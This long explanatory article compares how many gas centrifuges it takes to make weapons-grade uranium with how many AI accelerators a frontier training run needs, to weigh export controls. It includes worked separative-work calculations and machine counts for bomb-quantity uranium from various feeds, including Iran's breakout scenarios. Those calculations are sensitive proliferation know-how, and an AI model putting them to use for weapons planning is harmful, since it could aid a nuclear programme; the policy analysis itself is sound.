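# How many centrifuges make a bomb, and how many AI chips make a frontier model: what the numbers mean for export controls

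## What is being counted, and what would it mean for the count to matter?

Export controls are laws that bar companies from selling certain goods abroad without a government licence. They cover gas centrifuges and AI accelerators, both of which a buyer needs in large numbers. Gas centrifuges enrich uranium, and a state needs hundreds to thousands of them to produce the material for one nuclear weapon a year. AI accelerators do the arithmetic behind systems such as ChatGPT, and a developer needs tens or hundreds of thousands of them to train one of the most advanced models. How much a control achieves depends partly on those numbers. Smuggling a thousand machines is a different task from smuggling a hundred thousand, and a government that stops half of a shipment wants to know whether it has stopped the programme or only shrunk it.

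### What a centrifuge does

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope suitable for fission. Nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. Reactors typically run on uranium with 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, and weapons-grade uranium usually means 90 percent, according to Iran Watch's *Iran’s Centrifuges* (2023). A gas centrifuge raises the share of uranium-235 by spinning a uranium gas inside a cylinder. IN2P3's *A separation process economical in energy, but proliferating* gives the speed as 50,000 to 70,000 revolutions per minute. The heavier molecules tend to move towards the wall, and the operator draws off the gas that is slightly richer in uranium-235.

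A single centrifuge multiplies the uranium-235 share by only 1.2 to 1.5, according to the Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Uranium Enrichment Using Gas Centrifuges*, so gas that enters at 0.7 percent leaves at about 0.8 to 1.05 percent. That is too low for an ordinary power reactor, let alone a bomb. Engineers therefore pipe centrifuges together into a cascade. *Enrichment Cascades*, by Barzashka and Oelrich, explains that adding stages in series raises the concentration, while adding machines side by side within a stage raises the quantity, because a single centrifuge handles very little gas. Each stage sends its richer gas up to the next and, in almost all cascades, its poorer gas back down for another pass. Reactor fuel may take as many as 20 stages, and an enrichment plant usually holds thousands of machines.

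The separative work unit (SWU) measures the effort of enrichment. The number of SWU needed to produce a batch depends on its size, its final concentration and the starting uranium. Engineers rate a centrifuge by the SWU it delivers in a year. Iran's oldest model, the IR-1, delivers about 0.8, while Iran claims 10 for its IR-6.

The nuclear side also has an agreed threshold. International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors plan their work around the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material with which they cannot rule out that a state could make a nuclear explosive. For highly enriched uranium (20 percent or more uranium-235), the threshold is 25 kg of uranium-235, or about 28 kg of weapons-grade uranium metal. This figure allows for losses in manufacture, and the agency warns against confusing it with a critical mass. Breakout time is the time a state would need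 to produce one significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium from the centrifuges and uranium it already has. Iran Watch uses "sneakout" for doing this at a secret site.

### What an accelerator does

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the calculations in AI models, which are mostly enormous numbers of multiplications and additions. Each of these operations is called a FLOP. Nvidia's H100 is the standard example of an accelerator, and Google's TPU is another. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives the H100's specification as 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers.

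Training is the process that sets a model's parameters, the internal numbers on which its answers depend. The developer runs data through the model, measures the errors, adjusts the parameters slightly and repeats. The size of a training run is its total FLOP, and a frontier training run is about as large as the largest of its time. A round figure for such a run is 10^26 FLOP, which would take one H100 about 1,600 years at its full rated speed. In practice, chips run well below their rated speed during training.

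So the developer divides the work among chips that have to run together. This is partly because a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills the memory of 25 H100s before any calculation begins. Training also usually proceeds in shared steps. Each group of chips processes its own slice of the data, the groups pool their results, and all of them start the next step from the same updated parameters. A slow connection leaves every chip waiting, so developers build clusters, which are sets of accelerators networked closely enough to work on one job.

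Both counts, then, come from the same sum:

machines needed = total work ÷ (work per machine per year × years available)

Centrifuge work is measured in separative work units (SWU) and accelerator work in floating-point operations (FLOP). In both cases, the number of machines means little without knowing how long they will run. A state that can wait five years for its material needs a fifth as many centrifuges as a state that wants it in one year, unless that leaves a cascade too small to reach the required concentration.

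The resemblance between centrifuges and AI chips is limited because a single AI chip is useful on its own. Its owner can run a small model on it or train an even smaller one. This difference affects nearly every conclusion drawn from the numbers.

### Which unit?

How much a thousand centrifuges can enrich depends on the model. A thousand IR-6s would have more than ten times the output of a thousand IR-1s, if Iran's claim for the IR-6 holds. Some doubt is in order, because Iran's first claim for the IR-1, 2 to 3 SWU a year, was too high. A buyer can also import materials and parts instead of whole machines. Iran Watch lists what goes into a working cascade: carbon fibre, high-strength aluminium and maraging steel (a very strong alloy) for the machines; frequency converters for their power supply; and vacuum pumps and pressure gauges to run them. A state that can do its own machining may never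 buy a centrifuge, in which case a count of seized centrifuges would miss its programme.

Chips are hard to count because of how they are packaged. Nvidia's NVL72 rack holds 72 GB200 accelerators, mounted in pairs on 36 "superchips". Each accelerator consists of two pieces of silicon, which makes 144 pieces per rack. A customs report of "chips" could mean any of these units. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that US rules deal with part of the problem by adding up performance across a whole circuit board, so a maker gains nothing by mounting several weak chips on one board.

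Analysts mostly convert chip counts into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s that would supply the same computing capacity. Epoch AI counts one GB200 accelerator as 2.53 H100e, which puts the NVL72 rack at about 182. It estimates that about 700,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at a campus in Indiana come to only 470,000 H100e. The H100e is the best common unit available, but it is cruder than the SWU because it compares rated arithmetic speed and leaves out memory and networking. Nvidia's H200 counts as exactly one H100e because its rated speed is the same, even though its larger and faster memory makes it better for running big models.

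### What governments control

States that supply nuclear goods work from shared lists. The Zangger Committee, a group of parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty that first met in 1971, keeps a "trigger list" of nuclear materials and of equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making them. Exporting a listed item requires IAEA safeguards on the nuclear material involved. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has published guidelines since 1978, now in two parts. Part 1 has its own trigger list, which includes gas centrifuges and purpose-made components such as rotors. Part 2 covers dual-use goods, which also have ordinary industrial uses, including suitable grades of maraging steel and carbon fibre.

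The chip rules are newer and come from one country. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the office of the US Commerce Department that licenses such exports, released its first broad controls on advanced chips for China. They applied to chips that exceeded limits on both computing power and the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia responded with chips for the Chinese market that stayed under the link-speed limit. A year later BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the link-speed test. The main measure was still total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800. A data-centre chip now needed a licence at a TPP of 4,800, or at 1,600 if its performance per square millimetre was high enough. CSET thinks officials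 set the lower figure because they feared Chinese companies would train large models on greater numbers of weaker chips. The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement to 43 more countries and to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that sorted countries into tiers. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. Policy towards China then loosened for one class of chip. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) traces the change to President Trump's announcement on 8 December 2025 that the United States would allow H200 sales. The formal rule, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), followed in January. Officials now review applications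 for the H200 and similar or weaker chips case by case instead of presuming denial. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what its maker has shipped to customers in the United States, so the limit on quantity rises with American sales. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a November 2026 rule that sets a threshold on the computing power a data centre abroad may provide to Chinese companies without a licence.

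Controls of either kind can fail through diversion, in which a buyer acquires goods lawfully and redirects them to a company or country that is not allowed to have them. The IAEA uses the word more narrowly, for nuclear material that a state takes out of peaceful use, and its inspectors look for "protracted diversion", the removal of small amounts that add up to a significant quantity. Partial leakage means that some controlled items get through, but fewer than the full programme would need. Whether this is a failure depends on what the buyer wanted the items for.

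### Enough for what?

For a state that wants a bomb, "enough" centrifuges fairly clearly means the number that can produce material for one weapon before anyone intervenes. It can also mean enough for an arsenal, which mostly requires running the centrifuges for longer. Iran Watch estimates that a small secret site with IR-2m centrifuges, starting from natural uranium, could produce material for one weapon in as little as four months and, with the same machines, for five weapons in 20 months.

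On the AI side people use the word for at least four different things, and the numbers behind them need not be close.

The goal that requires the most computing at once is to match the current frontier run. The developer needs roughly as much computing as the leaders used for their largest run, and must complete it within months on chips that can work as one cluster. That amount rises whenever the leaders build a larger model.

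Reproducing last year's capability takes fewer accelerators, because the developer can use methods that others have since published and improved. A buyer who is content with a model one generation behind the leading ones may need no accelerators for training, since many such models were free to download when *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) surveyed the field.

Serving a finished model to its users, which engineers call inference, also takes chips. The number needed depends on how many users there are and how long the answers are. A ministry with ten thousand staff could run the same model on far fewer chips than a company with hundreds of millions of customers. Those chips can also be spread across many buildings, since each user's question can be processed independently.

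A large research programme needs computing capacity year after year, because a developer makes many smaller runs before committing to a big one, and most of them never become products. A rival with only enough chips for the final run would lack the capacity to work out what to run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, for research and inference together, with a 90 percent interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. It also reports that most of Anthropic's spending on computing that year went to research and training.

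A shipment far too small for a frontier training run can be ample for inference. A claim that some number of smuggled chips is "enough" or "too few to matter" is therefore incomplete until it names one of these purposes.

### Is the comparison a fair one?

The heads of AI companies have drawn nuclear comparisons for some time, but they disagree about whether selling chips is like selling nuclear weapons. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has likened the sale of advanced chips to China to the sale of nuclear weapons. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons* reports that Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, called the analogy "stupid". Both men have a commercial interest in the question, since Nvidia sells the chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers.

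Klyman and Piliero accept that the comparison holds in one respect, because both technologies require finite physical inputs, namely centrifuges (or reprocessed fuel) for a bomb and advanced chips for a frontier model. But they think it misleads overall, because nuclear programmes have a recognisable line between civil and military use and AI has none. That line is clearer for enriched uranium than for the centrifuge, which can enrich to reactor grade or weapons grade, as Iran Watch points out. An inspector can tell the two grades apart by measuring the concentration of uranium-235, but nobody has a comparable measurement for a cluster of AI chips.

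Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, reject the comparison more firmly. They argue that AI has no "excludable" input, meaning one that suppliers can reliably withhold as they do plutonium and enriched uranium. But enriched uranium is scarce largely because enrichment plants are hard to build. The chip's nearest counterpart is the centrifuge, a manufactured machine that a determined state can eventually learn to make, and the chip looks less exceptional in that comparison. Their point about copying is harder to answer. A trained model is software, so anyone who obtains it can duplicate it without owning the cluster that produced it, whereas no one can duplicate 25 kg of uranium-235.

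Their other objection, which bears directly on the counts, is that a state either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and even a crude one changes its position in the world, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with performance. If so, a centrifuge programme that stops before it has enough material for one weapon has gained little it can use, while a developer with a third of the chips it wanted still has a working system, though a less capable one. Horowitz and Kahn allow that a breakthrough to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, might be an exception because it could give its creator a lasting advantage, but they regard the idea as unproven.

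## How many centrifuges does one bomb a year take?

Starting from natural uranium, a state needs about 6,000 of Iran's oldest centrifuges, or 1,100 of its better ones, to produce enough material for one bomb a year. If it already has uranium enriched to 60 percent, about 140 of the oldest centrifuges or 25 of the better ones are enough. Both calculations start with the same formula for the separative work needed to produce one bomb's worth of material.

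### The work in one bomb

An enrichment plant splits its uranium into two streams. The product has a higher share of uranium-235 than the feed, and the waste, which engineers call tails, has a lower one. Let F, P and T be the masses of feed, product and tails, and x_F, x_P and x_T the share of uranium-235 in each. If the plant loses no material, then

F = P + T

F·x_F = P·x_P + T·x_T

Together these give the feed needed per kilogram of product:

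F/P = (x_P − x_T) ÷ (x_F − x_T)

Holdren, in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, points out that this ratio is the same for every enrichment technology. So is the separative work:

SWU = P·V(x_P) + T·V(x_T) − F·V(x_F)

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x))

The value function, V, measures how far a kilogram of uranium is from an even mixture of its two isotopes. It is zero at 50 percent uranium-235 and rises as the uranium gets closer to being purely one isotope. Natural uranium, at 99.3 percent uranium-238, therefore has a higher V than weapons-grade uranium. Separative work is the total V of the two streams that leave the plant minus the total V of the feed.

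Take the IAEA's significant quantity, 25 kg of uranium-235. At 90 percent enrichment that is 27.78 kg of uranium. Suppose the feed is natural uranium at 0.7 percent and the tails keep 0.3 percent, which Holdren calls a typical choice. The feed is then

27.78 × (0.900 − 0.003) ÷ (0.007 − 0.003) ≈ 6,230 kg

and about 6,202 kg of it leaves as tails. The three values of V are 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.885 for the feed, so

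SWU ≈ (27.78 × 1.758) + (6,202 × 5.771) − (6,230 × 4.885) ≈ 5,400

Published figures for the same task range from about 4,000 to 6,400 SWU because their inputs differ. *Calculating Output of the New Iranian Uranium Enrichment Plant* (Federation of American Scientists, 2009) gives 6,400 for almost exactly the same product. The formula produces that number if the tails contain only 0.2 percent uranium-235. That takes about five tonnes of natural uranium instead of six, but more enrichment work. Heinonen, a former IAEA deputy director-general for safeguards, uses a round 5,000. Lincy and Milhollin (2025), in *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*, use about 4,000 because they assume less uranium per bomb.

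These are all small amounts of enrichment work by civilian standards. On Holdren's figures, a large power reactor needs about 146,000 SWU a year, 27 times as much as the bomb in the example, so a plant too small to fuel one reactor can still be large enough to supply an arsenal.

### From work to machines

Dividing 5,400 SWU by a machine's annual output gives the number of machines needed to finish in a year.

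| Machine | SWU a year | Machines for one significant quantity a year, from natural uranium |
|---|---|---|
| IR-1, low estimate | 0.5 | 10,800 |
| IR-1, Iran's figure | 0.66 | 8,200 |
| IR-1, from production up to 2016 | 0.8 | 6,800 |
| IR-1, US figure | 0.9 to 1.0 | 5,400 to 6,000 |
| IR-2m or IR-4 | 4 to 5 | 1,080 to 1,350 |
| IR-6 | 6.6 | 820 |
| Modern Western commercial machine | 50 | 110 |

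These counts are minimums, since they have every machine running all year at its rating.

The first four rows all describe the IR-1, but the number of centrifuges needed doubles from the highest rating to the lowest. The lowest, 0.5, is a 2009 FAS estimate, and the 0.8 comes from Iran Watch. Both are based on output the IAEA reported, but in different years, so part of the gap may reflect real improvement in how Iran ran its plants. The other two figures come from the negotiations over Iran's programme. According to the Washington Institute, a think tank, the United States rated the IR-1 at 0.9 to 1.0 when it assessed how fast Iran could produce a bomb's worth of material, while Iran used 0.66.

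Each side's figure suited its bargaining position. If negotiators agree that Iran must stay a year away from a bomb's worth of material, which takes 5,000 SWU to produce, Iran can keep 5,000 machines rated at 1.0 or about 7,600 rated at 0.66. The American figure was also the cautious one, because a government that overrates the machines will expect a bomb too early rather than too late.

Iran Watch suggests that Iranian officials may have measured the IR-6's output by the mass of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin, instead of the mass of the uranium in it. This would inflate the number by a factor of 1.47. Dividing Iran's claim of 10 by 1.47 gives 6.8, close to the 6.6 that Lincy and Milhollin infer from the work IR-6 machines had to do at the Fordow plant in 2022.

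### Starting from enriched uranium

Natural uranium has about 142 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. At 5 percent enrichment, there are 19. At 60 percent there are two for every three atoms of uranium-235, and at 90 percent one for every nine. So a plant removes most of the unwanted atoms, and does most of the work, at concentrations that still look harmless. Holdren calculates that enriching uranium to 5 percent for reactor fuel takes 71 percent of the work needed to reach 93 percent, the enrichment that he says weapon designers prefer. Reaching 60 percent takes 97 percent of that work.

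Repeating the worked example with richer feed, and with everything else unchanged, gives these results:

| Starting material | Uranium needed (kg) | SWU | Machines at 0.9 SWU | Machines at 5 SWU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, 0.7% | 6,230 | 5,400 | 6,000 | 1,080 |
| 3.5% | 780 | 1,980 | 2,200 | 400 |
| 5% | 530 | 1,540 | 1,710 | 310 |
| 60% | 42 | 126 | 140 | 25 |

The operator can cut the work further by wasting uranium. For 3.5 percent feed, FAS assumes tails of 1 percent, which are richer than natural uranium. This takes only 1,328 SWU, compared with 1,980 in the table, but about 210 kg more feed. At FAS's low rating of 0.5, a plant of 3,000 IR-1s would need more than four years to make one bomb's worth from natural uranium and a little less than one year from 3.5 percent feed.

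For 60 percent feed, Lincy and Milhollin estimate 96 SWU per weapon, well below the 126 in the table, because they assume a smaller weapon. It requires 20 kg of 90 percent uranium in gas form, of which 16 kg remains after losses in conversion to metal. The 20 kg contains 18 kg of uranium-235, compared with the IAEA's 25 kg. They also assume tails of 1 percent, and they treat the feed as 54 percent because the IAEA describes it only as "up to" 60. With the same feed and tails, the IAEA's quantity would take 133 SWU.

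A later analysis by Iran Watch, which also published Lincy and Milhollin's timetable, uses the same 20 kg but lowers the tails to 0.3 percent, which gives 112 SWU per weapon. Breakout estimates can therefore differ because they assume different quantities per weapon or different tails, even when the analysts agree about Iran. With 60 percent feed, these assumptions hardly matter in practice, because all of the resulting SWU figures are small for a working plant. Iran Watch estimates that a typical Iranian cascade of IR-2m machines holds 174 centrifuges. At 4 SWU each, a cascade delivers about 700 SWU a year, enough in theory for five bombs from 60 percent material.

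### Did the 2015 agreement keep Iran a year away?

The same division gives breakout time when the number of machines is known. Iran's 2015 agreement with six powers can test this, because it limited both the machines and the uranium. Its text, in The Iran Primer's *The Final Deal*, limits enrichment capacity at Natanz to 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges for ten years. Iran could also keep up to 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched to no more than 3.67 percent, which contains about 203 kg of uranium.

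At the American rating of 0.9 SWU each, 5,060 machines deliver 4,554 SWU a year. Starting from natural uranium alone, they would need 14 months to produce one significant quantity. Iran's permitted stock could supply about 7.6 of the 27.8 kg, which would reduce the total work to about 4,450 SWU and the time to just under 12 months. This matches the one-year breakout time. The same calculation gives about 16 months on Iran's rating and 21 on the FAS rating.

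The machine limit accounts for only part of that year. Before the agreement took effect, about 9,000 IR-1s were running at Natanz, and Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* estimates that they could have produced enough for one warhead in less than two months. At 0.8 SWU a year each, 9,000 machines deliver only about 1,200 SWU in two months, less than a quarter of what it takes to make a bomb's worth from natural uranium. The estimate works only because Iran had a large stock of enriched uranium to feed in. Cutting the number of machines from 9,000 to 5,060 would by itself have lengthened two months to three and a half. The rest of the gain came mainly from cutting Iran's uranium stockpile, which the agreement reduced by 98 percent, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

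The agreement also put more than 13,000 centrifuges into storage in Iran under IAEA monitoring. Reinstalling them would have cut the breakout time to less than a year. Brookings' *Iranian Breakout Timelines in a Comprehensive Deal*, written before the deal was complete, argues that inspectors could hardly miss an extra 13,000 machines and that the discovery would bring an immediate response. That argument is plausible for thousands of IR-1s but less reassuring for a few hundred better machines, which could do as much enrichment.

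The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* recounts that supporters of the agreement cited the 12-month breakout time as proof of its success, while critics complained that it was "only" 12 months. Both sides relied heavily on the estimate, but the usual definition of breakout leaves out the time needed to design and assemble a weapon, which some observers put at two years (Henderson, *Iranian Nuclear Breakout*, 2021). FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) objects to the one-bomb threshold, because a state with material for only one bomb would use it up in a test, revealing its intentions without gaining a deterrent. If that is right, a rational state would wait until it had enough for at least two bombs, which doubles the relevant time or number of centrifuges.

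Neither objection undermines the centrifuge count. Adding centrifuges shortens only the enrichment stage, so that is the right stage to measure when estimating how much a centrifuge contributes. The objections do show that a breakout time of one month doesn't mean a country would have a bomb in one month.

### Eighteen thousand machines in 2025

The United States left the agreement in 2018, and from 2019 Iran abandoned its limits step by step. By late May 2025 Iran had about 18,000 centrifuges in operation at its declared sites. Iran Watch's count by model, multiplied by the outputs that Lincy and Milhollin assume, gives their capacity:

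| Model | Machines operating | SWU per machine | SWU a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| IR-1 | 7,260 | 0.8 | 5,800 |
| IR-2m | 5,666 | 4 | 22,700 |
| IR-4 | 2,489 | 4 | 10,000 |
| IR-6 | 2,552 | 6.6 | 16,800 |
| Total | 17,967 | | 55,300 |

The IR-1s made up 40 percent of the machines and about a tenth of the capacity. If all 18,000 machines had been IR-1s, they could have made fewer than three significant quantities a year from natural uranium. The actual mix could have made about ten. Holdren gives a higher range for the whole programme, 60,000 to 100,000 SWU a year, but he assumes 20,000 to 22,000 machines and 6 to 10 SWU for each of the newest. Even 100,000 SWU a year would not have been enough to fuel Iran's one power reactor, which needs around 150,000.

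At ten bombs' worth a year, enriching enough natural uranium for one bomb takes about five weeks, but Iran did not need to start from natural uranium. IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) lists its stock of uranium in gas form on 17 May: 2,221.4 kg enriched to no more than 2 percent, 5,508.8 kg to up to 5 percent, 274.5 kg to up to 20 percent and 408.6 kg to up to 60 percent. Norman (2025) reported in *Iran Builds Up Near Weapons-Grade Uranium Stockpile Despite Nuclear Talks* that the 60 percent material alone was enough for 10 weapons by the IAEA's measure. Iran Watch, which assumes a weapon needs less uranium, puts the number at 12, or more than two dozen if Iran also enriched the rest.

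With that feed, Lincy and Milhollin estimate that the production cascades at Natanz and Fordow could have finished enriching uranium for five weapons in about a week. They call this a theoretical minimum, since technical trouble or a decision to use fewer machines would slow the work. Starting from natural uranium, those cascades would have taken about five months to produce enough for the same five weapons.

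The difference is work that the centrifuges had already done, which a count of centrifuges alone leaves out. Holdren calculates that it takes 125 SWU to make one kilogram of 60 percent uranium from natural uranium. Iran's stock at that level had grown to 440.9 kg by 13 June 2025, when Israel began to bomb the Iranian sites (Liechtenstein, 2025, *Iran Increased Stockpile of Near Weapons-grade Uranium Before Israeli Attack*). Making that much takes about 55,000 SWU, or a full year's output from all 18,000 machines in the table.

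The omission matters most when few machines are left. Holdren considers a case in which Iran has 1 percent of its earlier centrifuges, around 200 machines, and a quarter of its 60 percent enriched uranium. With a total capacity of 1,000 SWU a year, the machines would produce about 70 kg of 93 percent enriched uranium in four and a half months, which he considers enough for three weapons. Under the 2015 limits, 5,060 machines needed a year to produce enough for one. The 200 machines are better than the IR-1, but they would have less than a quarter of the capacity that the agreement allowed. They would be faster because they would start with uranium already enriched to 60 percent.

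The number of centrifuges needed drops to zero if a state already has enough uranium enriched to 60 percent. Holdren agrees with Lincy and Milhollin that such uranium can be used in a weapon without further enrichment, though the weapon would be heavier or less powerful. When Iran's stock at that level stood at 43.1 kg, slightly more than one significant quantity, the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, published *Iranian Breakout Timeline Now at Zero*. Some work was still needed to make the material weapons-grade, but breakout time provides little warning once the feed is already highly enriched.

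The centrifuge count was also less reliable than the figure for enriched uranium. Iran stopped giving inspectors access to its centrifuge workshops in February 2021. Four years later, the IAEA could still account for the enriched uranium, relying on Iranian estimates for only a small share of it, but it no longer knew how many centrifuges Iran had built and said it could not restore that knowledge. An error of 200 machines matters little when a state starts from natural uranium and needs 6,000 IR-1s, but 200 uncounted machines are more than enough for a state with 42 kg of 60 percent uranium to make a bomb's worth within a year.

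## How many accelerators does a frontier training run take?

A training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP takes about 146,000 Nvidia H100s if it lasts 100 days, or about 58,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200s. A company that wants to keep up with the leading developers needs several times as many, because most of its chips are busy with experiments or with serving users. Both counts start from one formula:

total FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

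Peak speed is the chip's rated speed, and utilisation is the share of it that goes into useful training arithmetic. Chips lose the rest while they wait for data from memory or from each other, and when hardware breaks down.

A chip's peak speed depends on how many bits each number takes up. An H100 peaks at 1,979 trillion operations a second with 8-bit numbers and 989 trillion with 16-bit numbers, which developers have more often used for training. When Denain and Wu (2026) estimated the training costs of models from two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, they used an 8-bit speed for only one model. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists each H100 at 4,000 trillion operations a second, which is Nvidia's 8-bit rating for a special case in which the chip can skip half of the numbers because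 they are zero. Using that figure in the formula for an ordinary 16-bit run would give a quarter of the chips the run needs.

### Checking the formula on GPT-4

OpenAI has not published how it trained GPT-4, which it released in 2023. Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, described the training for paying subscribers of their newsletter. *GPT-4 Tokens*, an online summary of the leaked details, gives about 25,000 A100s (the model before the H100) for 90 to 100 days at 32 to 36 percent utilisation, and a total of about 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP. An A100's 16-bit peak is 312 trillion operations a second, according to lone17's notes on training. With the middle of each range, the formula gives

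25,000 × 312 trillion × 0.34 × 8.2 million seconds ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The ends of the ranges give 1.9 × 10^25 and 2.4 × 10^25. The leaked figures are therefore consistent with each other, but this is weak evidence that they are right, because whoever compiled them may have calculated one from the rest.

*GPT-4 Tokens* attributes the low utilisation partly to the many failures that forced OpenAI to restart from saved copies of the model. It also says that 8,192 H100s could repeat the training run in about 55 days. That would require 56 percent utilisation at the H100's 16-bit speed, and lone17 regards about 50 percent as really good. At GPT-4's own utilisation, 8,192 H100s would need about 90 days, so the newer chip cuts the number of chips to a third but does not shorten the run.

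### A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP

Now take a run about 23 times the size of GPT-4's. On H100s at 40 percent utilisation, for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), it needs

5 × 10^26 ÷ (989 trillion × 0.40 × 8.64 million) ≈ 146,000 chips

| Chip | Utilisation | Days | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 40% | 100 | 146,000 |
| H100 | 40% | 200 | 73,000 |
| H100 | 40% | 365 | 40,000 |
| H100 | 20% | 100 | 293,000 |
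| A100 | 40% | 100 | 464,000 |
| GB200 | 40% | 100 | 58,000 |
| GB200 | 20% | 100 | 116,000 |

A run that lasts twice as long needs half the chips. In principle, a developer could do this run with 40,000 H100s in a year. Developers don't stretch runs very far because, as Patel and Wong point out, engineers need results soon enough to learn from them and change the design. Competitors may also have overtaken the model by the time a year-long run finishes.

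The GB200 rows use Epoch AI's rate of 2.53 H100e per chip. Epoch AI (2026) derives its rates from 8-bit peak speeds, so the rows assume that the GB200 has the same advantage over the H100 at 16 bits. By the same method, one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100e, so the run would take about 64,000 of them. Training in 8-bit numbers can also reduce the count. Denain and Wu put its speed at about 1.5 times that of 16-bit training, which would reduce the number of H100s from 146,000 to about 96,000.

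Forty percent utilisation is somewhat optimistic. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 percent for the main phase of training on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, which would raise the count to between 167,000 and 390,000. They assume even lower utilisation for reinforcement learning, a later phase in which the model produces answers and learns from the scores they receive. Producing answers leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity unused, and it can occupy most of the chips. Lockwood's *MAI-1* describes Microsoft's largest reinforcement learning job for its model MAI-Thinking-1, in which 4,096 chips generated answers while 768 updated the model. A developer therefore needs more chips for the same total FLOP if it uses a larger share of them for reinforcement learning.

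### How large are the runs of 2026?

There appears to be no published estimate of training compute for the closed frontier models of 2026, whose parameters the developers do not release. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes the data on such models as limited after early 2025. The 5 × 10^26 run is therefore an illustration, and any accelerator count for a current frontier run must be inferred from the sites and fleets that could have carried it out.

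The numbers for older runs are firmer. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s in 2024 (Rahman 2024, *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*). That was fewer chips than GPT-4 took, but their combined peak speed was about twice as high. CSIS later estimated that the leading American runs used about 100,000 chips, citing xAI's cluster in Memphis, and expected clusters of 300,000 to 500,000 chips to follow.

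The largest sites have since passed that range, at least in H100e. Epoch AI gave these estimates at the end of November 2026. The last column divides each site's H100e by the 146,000 needed for the example run.

| Site | H100e | Power for computing hardware (MW) | Example runs it could hold at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis (SpaceXAI) | 1,475,000 | 1,246 | 10 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 1,019,000 | 824 | 7 |
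| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 818,000 | 1,037 | 6 |
| Prometheus (Meta) | 770,000 | 676 | 5 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 769,000 | 636 | 5 |

Which site is largest depends on the date and the measure. In August, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put the Memphis site at 1,112,000 H100e and 946 MW, based on the 110,000 GB200s and 330,000 similar GB300s in SpaceX's stock-market filing. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still used 946 MW on 6 November, so New Carlisle ranked first with 1,037 MW. On the same day, Epoch published a report, listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, that called Colossus 2 the largest in the world. Both rankings can be right, because New Carlisle provides only about two-thirds as much computing per megawatt as Colossus 2. By the end of the month, Epoch had raised its estimate for Colossus 2, which then led in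 both power and computing.

Elon Musk's own count was already higher in September. State of AI's *Compute Index* cites a social media post, not a filing, in which the chief executive said Colossus 2 had 110,000 GB200s and 440,000 GB300s. That would come to about 1.39 million H100e.

All of these rankings are uncertain. Epoch expects its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time, which for Colossus 2 gives a range of 890 to 1,740 MW. Estimates based on known chip numbers are more reliable than those based on visible cooling equipment. Epoch's projections also slip. A series it published in mid-2026 had Prometheus reaching a million H100e by 1 October, compared with 770,000 in the table. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that Epoch had earlier cut the site's planned size by 200,000 H100e, after an industry expert told it that some of the buildings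 were not for AI.

A site's size only roughly limits the size of a training run. The formula gives 40 days for the example run on the roughly 370,000 H100e that Fairwater Atlanta had in late 2025. This is close to the estimate in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) that the site could complete 23 runs of GPT-4's size in a month, or about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. But owners usually divide a large site among several jobs and customers. SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and with Cursor, which makes programming tools. A developer may also spread a run over more than one site, so that no single site's capacity limits it.

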